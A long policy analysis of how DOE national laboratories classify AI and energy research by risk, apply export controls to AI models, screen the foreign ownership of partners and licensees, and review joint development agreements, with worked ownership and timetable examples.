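Suppose mathematicians at a laboratory develop a training algorithm that reaches the same accuracy in slightly less time, and plan to publish it. It is green because it is ordinary basic research with no foreseeable harm to American commerce. If it instead cut training time by 90%, the yellow entry would fit, because the algorithm would work on battery and biotechnology data as well as on public test data and its economic value would be obvious. But a green entry would also fit if the funding terms required public release. DOE gives no rule for choosing between them. Reviewers would probably favour yellow if nobody had yet promised publication, but would have little basis for it if someone had.

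A surrogate model trained on yellow battery data is easier to classify. Suppose a team tests a new electrode material in cells smaller than 50 milliamp-hours, far smaller than a phone battery, and the cells perform about as well as the best commercial ones. That makes the battery work yellow. If the team then trains a model to predict the test results, so that engineers can skip most of the tests, the model is also yellow because it approximates yellow experiments. If the material later matures and its data becomes red, research that trains models on that data becomes restricted. The laboratory therefore has to review the model's colour whenever the battery work advances.

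The last example is an agentic system, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It uses the laboratory's proprietary gene-editing tools to redesign a microbe so that it makes a chemical at pilot scale. The biotechnology tables rate such pilot-scale work yellow when it has significant commercial value, and an agent with a target in a yellow field is also yellow. The same software would be green if it only scheduled instruments and cleaned up data. A general-purpose agent with no assigned field is hard to classify because it has no yellow target but is not limited to green work. The laboratory would have to grade each use, or limit what the agent may do before transferring it.

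### What yellow and red set in motion

DOE describes yellow topics as a "watch list". Each laboratory must have a way of monitoring its yellow topics, and may also add an access management plan or train staff in dealing with people from countries of risk.

For a red topic, the laboratory must write an access management plan, oversee the project regularly and protect it throughout its life. The plan describes the restricted work, names the lead researcher and sets out how the laboratory will secure intellectual property before publishing. Researchers mark draft papers as controlled information until the laboratory approves their release, and the laboratory notifies the DOE programme that paid for the work. According to a presentation published by the National Academies, the laboratory controls these plans, which provide for eventual publication.

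A red rating matters most when the other party is from a country of risk. If a Chinese national asks for access to red work, the local DOE office must first agree to consider the request. The laboratory then explains how the access would benefit the United States, DOE's counterintelligence office vets the person, and an under secretary or a delegate decides. DOE recommends applying 45 days before the visit. A joint project on a red topic with an entity from a country of risk also needs an exemption from an under secretary.

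The appendix links the matrix to DOE's rules on foreign visitors, joint development, work for hire, travel and publication, but lists no rule on licences. Berkeley Lab's list of screening points also omits licences, so a red grade may not by itself bring extra review when a laboratory licenses an AI model to an American company. Berkeley Lab's intellectual property office does learn about red inventions, because the lab tells researchers to report them through a protected drive instead of the normal website.

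The other gap is that outside scientists can use many of DOE's research facilities under a standard user agreement without going through the matrix review, except at the nuclear weapons laboratories. Several of DOE's largest supercomputers are available under these agreements, and DOE notes that a large allocation of time on them can give a competitive advantage even when the calculations are not sensitive. The computing centres do screen foreign users in other ways.

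### Export control of models and technical information

Under Commerce's rules, an exporter may need a licence for any of three reasons. The item may be on the control list, where each entry has a code and a description. The buyer or the use may be forbidden, as with some foreign military intelligence work. Or Commerce may send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for named products from then on.

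In January 2025 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security added an entry to the list for the weights of certain advanced AI models whose developers keep the weights private. According to a summary on JD Supra, the entry covered models that took 10²⁶ or more operations to train. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule containing the entry. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the bureau formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026. The bureau also removed a related rule that extended the control to some items made abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

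The control list currently has no entry written for model weights, but laboratory staff still have to check what a model contains. Design data for a controlled item may stay controlled when it becomes training material, and the model may be able to repeat it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer from a model could be controlled technology if it gives information needed to develop a controlled item.

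The deemed export rule treats a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. For AI, it is hard to decide what counts as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who receives the weights probably receives the technology, because weights and architecture together are the whole working model. Someone who only sends questions over the internet sees neither the weights nor the architecture. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. The rules on releases within the United States also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from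 it. By analogy, ordinary use of a model would not become a release just because distillation is possible.

Commerce may be moving away from this view. It had long advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, since the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Its November 2026 rule restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this restriction as a significant exception to the old advice. The bureau's announcement of the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), discusses chips and servers but not models.

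### Fundamental research

Most laboratory AI avoids export control through the fundamental research exclusion. If a team publishes a paper but keeps the weights and the unwritten details of training, the exclusion covers only the paper, and the rest must be checked separately. This matters more for AI than for many sciences because the team often holds back the most useful product of a project.

Law firms were already describing pressure on universities to be more restrictive, and DOE's practice added to it in 2026. Under the matrix, a method can qualify as fundamental research under export law and still be yellow, because the green entry also requires that publication have no foreseeable harmful effect on American commercial development. That test did not come from President Reagan's policy of keeping fundamental research open, which relies on classification when national security requires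 control. The laboratory intends to publish red work eventually, but it decides when. Even a temporary hold may harm a doctoral student or university partner who needs a paper soon.

DOE's specialists also argue for openness in the accelerator section of the same document. They warn that restricting a field without investing in it would leave the United States behind, and that closed projects would lose access to methods that only foreign groups are studying. The argument applies to AI as long as other countries publish work that American laboratories can use. It is weaker for a finished model, which a foreign state can use immediately without contributing anything in return.

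### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 Commerce restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, that were not on any control list. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in April to only a few dozen trusted organisations because it thought the model was too dangerous for the public. In June it released Fable 5, essentially the same model with safeguards, to everyone. On 2 June the White House had created a voluntary system that let the government review advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic had given the government early access to Fable 5, according to an analysis on Mondaq.

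The 12 June licence requirement came in an "is informed" letter, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented. According to Mondaq, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

Commerce gave little explanation for the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, and that it had reviewed a demonstration and found only minor software flaws that other public models could also detect. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence users from countries including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military uses it feared. Without those details, outsiders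 cannot judge whether the danger justified the order.

On 18 June members of the House wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to object to what they saw as a significant new use of export control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government. It argued that a customer's access to a model is not a release of technology, and that the law protects the free exchange of such information.

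Commerce lifted the requirement in two steps. On 26 June it exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but kept Fable 5 restricted (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June it withdrew the requirement entirely. Lutnick based the withdrawal on the bureau's evaluation of the risk of diversion (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). He also said that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

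After this episode, a laboratory can rely less on its own classification of a model. Its export control staff could correctly find that the model needs no licence, and a letter could impose a licence requirement the same evening. A laboratory or licensee that cannot tell its users' nationalities would then have to choose, as Anthropic did, between breaking the order and shutting the service down. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality.

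### The proposed 90-day intelligence assessment

Section 709 of the Senate's bill, S. 4615, would require the Director of National Intelligence to prepare an intelligence assessment before Commerce licenses an AI export. The Senate Intelligence Committee calls such analyses "proliferation assessments", a term familiar from nuclear weapons control. The committee's summary describes no power for the Director to block a licence.

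The 90 days would in effect be a minimum wait for each licence the section covers, three times as long as an agency has to object to a CRADA. The delay could matter more than the analysis to an ordinary research partner in an allied country.

The section would also miss many cases because it depends on Commerce granting a licence. Commerce may have few such licences to grant now that the control list no longer has an entry for model weights. The section would not have applied to either step of the retreat in June, because Commerce removed a requirement and did not issue licences under it. It also would not require intelligence analysis before Commerce imposes a restriction, which is when Kessler said nobody else needed to be consulted.

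### Vague words and fixed numbers

One objection to tests such as "order of magnitude" is that they let the laboratory choose the grade, and it has reasons to choose the lighter one. Its contractor earns credit for transferring technology, and its scientists want to publish and hire freely. At Berkeley Lab, the researcher's division director makes the initial decision and brings in a subject expert if needed. In the battery field, DOE has business development staff join the experts who judge the intellectual property, although the experts decide the colour. Two laboratories could also grade the same method differently, and a partner that met resistance at one might try the other.

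The usual objection to fixed numbers is that they go out of date, and DOE's experience supports it. In September 2024 Commerce introduced export controls on quantum computers based on the number of qubits, their basic units. DOE then had to remove overlapping limits from its own matrix and realign others. A number can also measure the wrong thing from the start. The old control on model weights was based on the amount of computing used in training, but a developer can use distillation to give a smaller model much of a stronger one's ability, and that smaller model might never reach the limit.

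Even entries with precise numbers require judgement. For transport batteries, the yellow entry requires a test cell to show less than 80 percent "capacity fade" over 300 cycles. Read literally, a cell that had lost three quarters of its capacity would pass, so the intended requirement is presumably that the cell keep 80 percent. DOE also says in one paragraph that battery work becomes red when it beats the best existing technology on at least one measure, and in another that it becomes red while still approaching that level. Experts may depart from the table in any case.

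The stronger argument for flexible wording in the AI section is that the public part of the dispute concerns green and yellow, where a wrong grade changes little because yellow brings few mandatory controls. The line between yellow and red matters far more, and outsiders cannot see how DOE draws it. If the nonpublic tests are as loose as the public ones, the critics' objection is serious, because a technology wrongly graded yellow instead of red would avoid headquarters review altogether.

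The battery section has errors, but it offers a workable middle course. DOE publishes the performance of the best current cells each year, and reviewers compare new work with those figures, so the comparison stays current without a new rule. No single benchmark would work for all of AI, but reviewers could record which existing system they compared a model with, how much better the model was, and the date of the comparison. A counterintelligence officer could then check the grade later, and a second laboratory could apply the same standard. DOE does not list such a record among the required contents of an access management plan.

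## Checking who is behind the other party

Once officials know how sensitive an item is, they check who would receive it. They look for foreign ownership, control or influence, meaning any stake, right or relationship through which a foreign interest could direct a company or gain its technology. They start with the company's legal identity and its owners, then search government lists, examine its finances, patents and research ties, and decide whether they can reduce any risk they find. Agencies wrote most of the published procedures to screen companies that apply for grants. An office that licenses a laboratory's model can ask the same questions, but fewer rules require it to.

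### Identifying the legal entity

Several companies may share one trading name. A group might have a parent in Delaware, an engineering subsidiary in Toronto and another in Shenzhen. A licence normally binds only the company that signs it. The screener needs the signing company's exact registered name and the names of its parents and subsidiaries, and needs to know which of these companies will store the model weights and employ the people who use them. State registration records seldom name a private company's shareholders, so the screener also has to ask for the capitalisation table, which shows who holds shares, options and loans that can turn into shares.

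Applicants to the federal small business research programmes state on a standard form whether they have a parent, joint venture or subsidiary that is based in a foreign country of concern or receives money from one, and whether they have venture capital or institutional investors. All 11 participating agencies use the form, according to *Small Business Research Programs* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

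Agencies then compare the answers with outside records. The Air Force paid a commercial supplier to adapt a business intelligence platform that, among other things, searches for public evidence that the people named in an application work at the company. The Air Force offers the tool to other agencies for a fee, and DOE was among those considering it, according to GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2024).

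### Tracing the owners

An American start-up might want to license a laboratory's model. Fund A owns 30 percent of the start-up, fund B owns 80 percent of fund A, and a foreign state bank owns all of fund B. Multiplying the shares gives the bank an indirect stake of 24 percent (1.00 × 0.80 × 0.30). If the only test is whether a foreign state owns half the company, the start-up passes.

The bank's share of the profits is 24 percent, but its share of the votes may be different. If both funds are ordinary companies in which the majority shareholder decides, the bank controls B, B controls A, and the bank can direct all 30 percent of the votes. That could make it the largest voter in a start-up whose other shares are spread among founders, staff and small investors. But many venture funds are partnerships in which outside investors supply nearly all the money and a manager with a small stake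 casts the votes. In that case the bank might have no vote, and the screener should investigate the manager. Only the funds' agreements show which arrangement applies.

Early investors often negotiate rights that do not depend on the size of their stake. A director from fund A would see the start-up's budgets and product plans, and could ask why its engineers chose a particular training method. A veto over new share issues would let the fund block a rescue by an American investor. If the fund has also lent money, it may have a claim on the start-up's patents and code. Whatever the contract terms, a start-up with six months of money left has reason to please an investor it hopes will fund the next year. CFIUS looks for such rights in the investments it reviews, but a laboratory negotiating a licence has to find them itself.

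### Searching the government lists

The screener next searches the main lists for the party that will sign and for every company and person in its ownership chain. The lists differ in whom they cover and in what a match means.

| List or legal category | Whom it covers | What a match means |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's Entity List | Foreign companies, institutions and people that Commerce considers a threat to national security or foreign policy | An exporter needs a licence to send them items covered by the export rules |
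| Defense Department's section 1260H list | Chinese companies that operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, and that the Pentagon links to China's military or defence industry | The Pentagon cannot contract with them directly, and they may lose some research funding |
| DOE's "entity of concern" | Anyone on either list above, on an older Pentagon list or on a list under the Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act, and anyone the Energy Secretary finds to be an "unmanageable threat" | DOE cannot give them support authorised by the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, or awards of $10 million or more from its 2026 funds |
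| Small business research law of 2026 | Applicants with a security risk that connects them to anyone on eight lists, including the Entity List and the 1260H list | The agency must reject the application |

The export rules generally do not cover openly published papers and software, so a company on the Entity List can still read a laboratory's published paper. A transfer between two American companies inside the United States is also not ordinarily an export, even if one of them has a listed shareholder.

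The 1260H list is named after a section of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021. In June 2026 the Pentagon expanded it from about 130 entities to 188, according to WKYU's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese* (2026). The additions included Alibaba and Baidu. The Pentagon had listed Tencent in 2025, so the list now includes three of China's leading AI companies, according to Avcıoğlu's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list of firms allegedly aiding Chinese* (2026). Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reported that the ban on direct Pentagon contracts with the newly listed companies took effect on 30 June.

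The Pentagon's grounds for listing a company can be broad. It listed Alibaba for its affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees Chinese technology policy, and the robot maker Unitree for accepting a government designation for innovative smaller firms. Alibaba and Baidu, which is also listed, both deny any basis for their listing. These grounds show closeness to the Chinese state but are weak evidence that a company would pass a particular model to the army. A listing still has legal consequences, and a company on the Pentagon's list automatically becomes an entity of concern at DOE.

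Failing to find a name on a list proves even less. The bank in the example could belong to a foreign state and not appear on any list. Lists also change. According to Avcıoğlu, the Pentagon posted a version of the 1260H list in February 2026 and soon withdrew it, and the June version restored two Chinese memory chip makers. A screener should therefore record the date of each search and repeat the search before signing.

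The statute that defines an entity of concern, 42 U.S.C. 18912, covers more than the names on the lists. In the text published by FindLaw, the ban on support extends to anyone who owns or controls such an entity, anyone it owns or controls, and anyone under common ownership or control with it. Congress set no percentage threshold for ownership or control. The statute uses the word "individual" for these affiliates, so a strict reader might doubt that the ban reaches affiliated companies, although nobody can own an individual. If the state bank were an entity of concern and DOE read the ban to include companies, funds A and B would clearly be barred. The start-up's position would depend on whether A's 30 percent and its contractual rights amounted to control.

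The Energy Secretary can waive the ban in the national interest after giving two congressional committees at least two weeks' notice. Someone who receives support in breach of the ban loses that support and normally cannot get more for one to ten years. The definition of support covers grants, contracts, loans and other activities that the 2022 act authorises, but does not mention licences. Laboratories license their technology under older laws, so a licence probably falls outside the ban.

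The $10 million limit comes from DOE's appropriations law for fiscal 2026. The Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026) applies it to grants and cooperative agreements, including older awards that receive 2026 money for the first time and awards that a later change raises above $10 million. An early-stage AI company would probably ask for much less.

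### Where Commerce's 50 percent rule stands

A name search misses a listed company's unlisted subsidiaries. Commerce tried to close this gap in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by parties on the Entity List or on a list of military end users (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS significantly expands application of export control restricted party lists*, 2025). The rule also covered companies owned by parties under certain Treasury sanctions (National Law Review, *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains*, 2026). An exporter that knew a listed party might own a customer had to work out the ownership percentages, and might need a licence if it could not.

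The rule was in force for about six weeks. After trade talks with China, Commerce suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. During the suspension, Commerce has returned to its older "legally distinct" standard, under which the controls generally apply only to the listed party, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*.

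The suspension is part of a trade bargain in which Beijing suspended its restrictions on rare earth mineral exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The law firm warns that Commerce can bring the rule back without further notice, and that exporters must still follow up on warning signs about ownership. A laboratory that signs a five-year licence would be unwise to assume that the current standard will last.

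If the rule returns unchanged, it will also count the whole stake held by an unlisted company that is itself restricted because of who owns it, instead of multiplying the percentages as in the example (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Suppose the state bank is on the Entity List. Fund B is restricted because the bank owns all of it, and fund A is restricted because B owns 80 percent of it. A's whole 30 percent stake in the start-up then counts, rather than 24 percent. The start-up still passes, and the rule would not cover it anyway because it is an American company.

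Suppose fund A owns 30 percent of a start-up registered in Singapore, and fund C owns 20 percent. Listed company B owns 80 percent of fund A, and another listed company owns 80 percent of fund C. Multiplying the stakes gives 24 + 16 = 40 percent, which passes. Commerce's method counts each fund's full stake and gives 30 + 20 = 50 percent, which does not pass. However, if B's share of fund A fell to 49 percent, A would no longer be restricted and its stake would presumably not count. A foreign state that knows the rule can keep its holdings just below the line, and the votes and board seats may not change.

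### Funding, patents and research ties

Some foreign relationships do not involve shares. Under a bill (Congressional Record, 2026) that became law in April, agencies that fund small businesses must examine an applicant's loans and guarantees as well as its equity. They must also examine its investors, technology licences and joint ventures in countries of concern, and the bill sets no minimum size for these. Existing licences deserve particular attention in AI, because if a start-up has promised a Chinese partner rights to all improvements in its product, the partner may have a claim on whatever the start-up builds with the laboratory's model.

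Patent records can show who worked together on an invention and who ended up owning it. The Air Force turned down one applicant that had filed patents with a university affiliated with the Chinese government and had not disclosed significant funding from a Chinese venture capital firm. DOE looks for inventors who transfer patents to foreign entities after filing. A clean patent search is only mildly reassuring, because patent offices usually don't publish applications for 18 months and AI companies keep many of their methods secret instead of patenting them.

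Research ties need the most interpretation because scientists in most fields publish with colleagues abroad. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration funded an applicant whose staff had co-written papers with foreign researchers, because those researchers were not involved in the project. Military Times reported that co-authorship with a scientist in China is also not enough by itself for the Pentagon to refuse a grant. The Education Department funded a company that employed someone educated in a country of concern, after finding that the person had no affiliation there in the past ten years. Agencies vet individual foreign researchers at laboratories under separate rules.

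### DOE's three-phase review

As deputy energy secretary, Turk (2024), in *Department of Energy Research, Technology, and Economic Security Framework*, set out how DOE combines these checks when it gives grants and loans. A specialist office leads the review and consults the department's technical programmes and its Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence. The review has three phases:

1. Before DOE publishes a call for applications, the office assesses how risky the technology is and adds the disclosures that applicants must make.
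2. Before DOE tells applicants the results, the office examines those whom reviewers have recommended and the alternates. For a loan, it does so before DOE settles the main terms.
3. While the award is being negotiated and during the project, a change in the work, the staff or the owners can prompt another review.

Under DOE's 2026 instructions, every call goes through phase 1, but only calls the office identifies as risky go on to phase 2. A mistake in phase 1 can therefore let a whole group of applicants through without a detailed check. Phase 3 depends largely on companies reporting their own changes, although the office also does some monitoring.

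In phase 2, reviewers read the technical description, the CVs of the main staff, and the applicant's disclosures of other funding and foreign connections. They can also use public records and classified sources. They assess ownership and control, regulatory or criminal trouble, suppliers of sensitive equipment, and ties to organisations on the government lists. For individuals, they look at foreign funding and talent programmes, through which some governments recruit researchers abroad. A person's foreign birth or citizenship is not in itself a risk factor.

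DOE considers the dates of ties, because before 2019 it and other agencies encouraged some collaborations that they now regard as risky. For past ties to a listed organisation, reviewers consider when the government listed it. They also weigh each tie against the technology, so the same investor might be acceptable in a project on scheduling software but not in one on battery models.

If the office has doubts, it contacts the person or company directly and tries to explain why it is asking. Turk's framework warns applicants that disclosed relationships are more likely to have "a path forward" than hidden ones. When DOE removes an individual from a project, that person can ask for reconsideration, and the deputy secretary decides. The framework offers no such procedure to a subcontractor or supplier that DOE removes, although losing the work could seriously harm a small company.

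The framework covers grants and loans but does not mention laboratory licences. A start-up that holds both a DOE grant and a laboratory licence may already have gone through this review for the grant, and the transfer office would benefit from asking for the result.

### Due diligence on small businesses

The Small Business Innovation Research and Small Business Technology Transfer programmes pay small companies to develop new technology. Agencies with large outside research budgets must set aside 3.2 percent of those budgets for the first programme, and the largest must set aside another 0.45 percent for the second. Most of these deals give the company money rather than existing government technology, but they still determine who will own the technology developed with public money. Companies must generally be at least half owned and controlled by American citizens or permanent residents.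 The start-up in the ownership example could qualify, because fund A holds only 30 percent.

In 2022 Congress required each agency to check applicants' cybersecurity, patents, employees' affiliations and foreign ownership. GAO reported in November 2024 that every agency except the Environmental Protection Agency had found foreign risks in at least one of these areas. Employee affiliations and ownership in countries of concern were the most common problems. GAO's examples show that agencies respond to concealment as well as to foreign ties. The Department of Homeland Security refused an applicant that had hidden foreign affiliations, even though the project's results were meant to be shared internationally and the ties probably posed no real danger.

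Six agencies used their counterintelligence staff to search classified and public sources for information on applicants. The Air Force, the National Institutes of Health and DOE had written procedures for this, and DOE had hired three counterintelligence specialists for the work. GAO's main criticism was that Homeland Security, the Environmental Protection Agency and NASA had no written procedure for requesting such help or passing on the results. At Homeland Security, the programme and counterintelligence offices also disagreed about whether programme staff needed top secret clearances to use the findings. GAO recommended that all three agencies write their procedures down, and they agreed. In January 2026 GAO reported that they were still working on the procedures.

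The other five agencies did not use counterintelligence analysis. Some lacked the resources, and others relied on public information or had not needed the analysis for their decisions. Classified information is not always useful for these small awards, but an agency that never requests it cannot know when it would have helped.

The checks also take time. All the agencies told GAO that the checks had made it harder to notify applicants on schedule, and DOE, Education and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had needed waivers of the 90-day deadline.

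Congress let both programmes lapse at the end of September 2025 and took six months to agree on new terms. President Trump signed the law reviving them on 13 April 2026, and they now run until 30 September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). The law requires an agency to reject an application if it has links to the eight lists, if the main source for a security risk is classified, or if the agency decides for another reason that the risk warrants refusal.

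The law also requires agencies to give a rejected company notice and the basis for the decision, as far as national security allows. A company that loses an award because of classified information may therefore learn little about what it needs to change, although it can apply again in a later round.

### Transportation's AI tool and failed start-ups

The Transportation Department, one of the 11 agencies, has gone further than most in automating these checks. Neil Chaudhry, the adviser quoted earlier, said its AI tools look for direct links between lead researchers and Chinese Communist Party leaders or Russian oligarchs, including through several layers of venture funds. He said the department wants to avoid a "fishing expedition" and that the search concerns questionable sources of money, not nationality or skin colour.

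Outsiders cannot judge how well the tool works. The Vanguard USA, citing Nextgov/FCW, reported that Chaudhry did not name the supplier, the model or the number of grants checked, and that the tool is not in the department's latest public inventory of AI systems. Former officials and academics quoted by Military Times warn that automated vetting can misread research partnerships and say human analysts should make the final judgement.

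Chaudhry's worry about failed start-ups is harder to address by checking names. When a company closes, it usually sells its assets to pay its debts, and an AI company may own little besides code, data, weights and patents. The buyer could be a foreign competitor that would not have passed the original screening. An investor who lent money against the company's intellectual property may be able to take it without a sale. The government's licence to the inventions does not by itself prevent the company from selling them.

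When a company fails, copies of model weights may remain on laptops and rented servers that nobody is still paid to clean up. The company may also have no staff left to report a change of ownership, so the agency may learn of a sale only after it has happened, if at all.

Screening before the deal can at least show who would have first claim on the start-up's assets. In the ownership example, the screener should find out whether fund A has lent money to the start-up as well as bought shares in it. A secured loan could give the state bank's fund the model when the company can no longer protect it.

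### Reducing the risk or refusing the deal

Agencies differ on what to do when they find a problem. DOE says it prefers to reduce the risk where possible, for example by requiring signed certifications or extra reporting, adding special terms, or removing a person, subcontractor or supplier. The Air Force typically refuses the award. Its officials told GAO that tracking reports, visiting sites and auditing companies would take too much staff time, and that a failed safeguard could expose large amounts of protected information. Across the agencies, GAO heard more about refusals than about awards with safeguards.

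Two cases in GAO's 2024 report resemble the ownership example. A NASA applicant disclosed a small investment from a company partly owned by a Chinese state-owned aerospace and defence corporation. NASA made the award and increased its monitoring. The National Science Foundation refused another applicant, partly because its lead researcher had raised significant money from a firm in China and its business had earned revenue through a Chinese subsidiary. The size of the stake, the number of ties and the applicant's openness all seem to have mattered, but GAO did not report any ownership percentage at which an agency refuses an award.

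For the start-up with the state bank behind it, a sensible decision would depend on what the laboratory would transfer. If the deal covers only a published patent, the laboratory could go ahead. If it includes weights and unpublished training methods for a yellow topic, the laboratory could ask fund A to give up its board seat, its veto and its access to technical information before signing. If the topic is red or the fund refuses, rejecting the deal is safer than relying on monitoring.

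## Reviewing a joint development agreement

A joint project can put the partner's engineers beside laboratory staff for years, so the review must cover those people as well as the company and the technology. A DOE laboratory can often approve a CRADA with a wholly American company on its own authority. If the partner is foreign or foreign-owned, the agreement also goes to the DOE field office that oversees the laboratory, and then to six offices at headquarters.

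Most of this procedure comes from the Department of Energy's *Foreign Engagements with DOE National Laboratories* (2019), or Policy 485.1A. The policy replaced a January 2017 version, according to the department's catalogue entry, *DOE P 485.1A, Foreign Engagements with DOE National Laboratories*. The CRADA order of August 2026 directs laboratories to follow the policy's current version, which still appears to be the 2019 text.

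### Which partners count as foreign

Under the policy, foreign entities include foreign governments, international organisations, companies formed abroad and people who are not American citizens or nationals. They also include any company registered in the United States that a foreign government, firm or person owns, controls or influences. An Ohio company with a local workforce is therefore a foreign entity if its parent company is in Japan.

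The policy sets no percentage for "influences" and gives no method for tracing ownership through several funds. The start-up in the previous section, whose ownership traces through two funds to a foreign state bank, would count as foreign if the laboratory thought the bank had influence. If the laboratory looked only at the 30 percent stake and the American founders, it might treat the start-up as domestic, and the steps below would not apply.

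The policy covers CRADAs, Strategic Partnership Projects, memoranda of understanding and a more flexible form of paid research called an Agreement for Commercializing Technology. It covers other binding contracts only if they require the laboratory to do work for the foreign party, so it does not cover a plain licence.

The Department of Energy's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), an order dated the same day as the CRADA order, applies the same checks when an outside sponsor hires a laboratory instead of signing a CRADA. It also requires consent from the programme that developed a technology before the laboratory uses it for a foreign sponsor.

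### The Risk Matrix check and exemptions

If the partner is from a country of risk, the field office and the laboratory first determine whether the project falls in a red area of the Risk Matrix. If it does not, the project goes to the ordinary headquarters review. A Chinese company can therefore propose joint work on a yellow AI topic without an exemption.

A red project ends at this point unless the field office agrees to ask for an exemption. The policy mentions no appeal against its refusal. If the office agrees, the request goes through these steps:

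1. The field office and laboratory write a justification that explains how the project would benefit the United States.
2. The headquarters office that oversees the laboratory and the one responsible for the research programme must both agree.
3. The Federal Oversight Advisory Body, the DOE group that maintains the matrix, makes a recommendation. The August 2026 order does not mention this step, but the older policy still requires it.
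4. The responsible under secretary, or a delegate, approves or refuses the exemption.

An exemption only lets the project enter the ordinary headquarters review, where any office can still object. DOE can also exempt whole categories of work, such as projects under agreements between governments.

The exemption process does not apply to a partner from Japan or Germany, even if the topic is red. The policy does not explain how to assign a country to a company with mixed ownership. A Japanese manufacturer with a large Chinese shareholder might count as Japanese, and its red project would then avoid the exemption process. The counterintelligence office would have to catch the problem in the later review.

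### The master scope of work

DOE has meanwhile been reducing its own part in ordinary CRADAs. In *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), its August announcement of revised laboratory directives, DOE said it wanted to remove outdated and duplicative requirements and give scientists more time for research. It cited more than three decades of recommendations from Congress, GAO and others.

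The contractor that runs a laboratory can approve some cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) without a federal official approving each one, mainly by using a master scope of work. This is a description of a type of project that the contracting officer approves in advance. It could cover machine-learning models for unrestricted materials research, for example. When a new partner proposes a project of that type, the contractor writes a determination that the project fits the description. The contractor then regularly reports the CRADAs it has approved to the contracting officer, perhaps monthly. If the head of the field office finds that a contractor has misused its authority to sign, the head must withdraw that authority immediately.

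Foreign engagements must get their own approvals before they can enter a master scope. A master scope describes the work, not the partner, so the contracting officer who signed it could not have known which foreign company would later ask to take part. The contractor's scientists can judge whether a model fits the description, but they are poorly placed to judge American policy towards the partner's government or the classified record on the partner's parent company. Once headquarters has agreed, the project can use the master scope like any other, without a second full review by the contracting officer.

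The arrangement depends on the contractor recognising a foreign partner. If it mistakes a foreign-influenced start-up for an American one, it can sign the CRADA itself, and the contracting officer may learn of the agreement weeks later from a list. U.S. Department of Energy rules do not require that list to describe the partners' owners. Adding a short ownership statement to each entry would take little effort and let the field office spot such errors.

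### Six offices and twenty business days

Suppose an Ohio company, wholly owned by a Japanese battery manufacturer, wants to develop an AI model with a DOE laboratory. The model would propose new electrode designs and predict how long each would last. The laboratory would contribute battery test data, an existing surrogate model and computing time. The company would contribute money, engineers and its own test results. The laboratory grades the work yellow.

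Six headquarters offices must each agree to the project. The policy leaves them to review it independently and does not list questions for them to ask, but their responsibilities suggest what each would ask.

| Headquarters office | Likely question about the battery model |
|---|---|
| The office that oversees the laboratory | Would the project fit the laboratory's mission, or take staff and computing time from DOE's own work? |
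| The office responsible for the battery programme | Did the programme pay for the surrogate model, and would sharing it give away a lead that the programme is trying to build? |
| International Affairs | Is the project consistent with American policy towards Japan? |
| General Counsel | Does the laboratory have the right to share all the data, and do the patent and manufacturing terms meet the law? |
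| Intelligence and Counterintelligence | Who else could obtain the model through the parent, such as a Chinese shareholder or joint venture? |
| Nonproliferation and Arms Control | Would any of the code or data need an export licence for Japan? |

With no unusual delays, the project might follow this timetable:

| Date | Step | What could stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 to 8 January 2027 | The laboratory traces the company's owners, grades the topic, checks export control and drafts the statement of work | The laboratory finds an owner or a use that it cannot accept |
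| 11 January | The field office confirms that the partner is not from a country of risk, and the proposal goes to headquarters | If the parent were Chinese and the topic red, the field office could decline to seek an exemption |
| 9 February | The 20-business-day target for a reply expires | One of the six offices refuses, or headquarters asks for more time |
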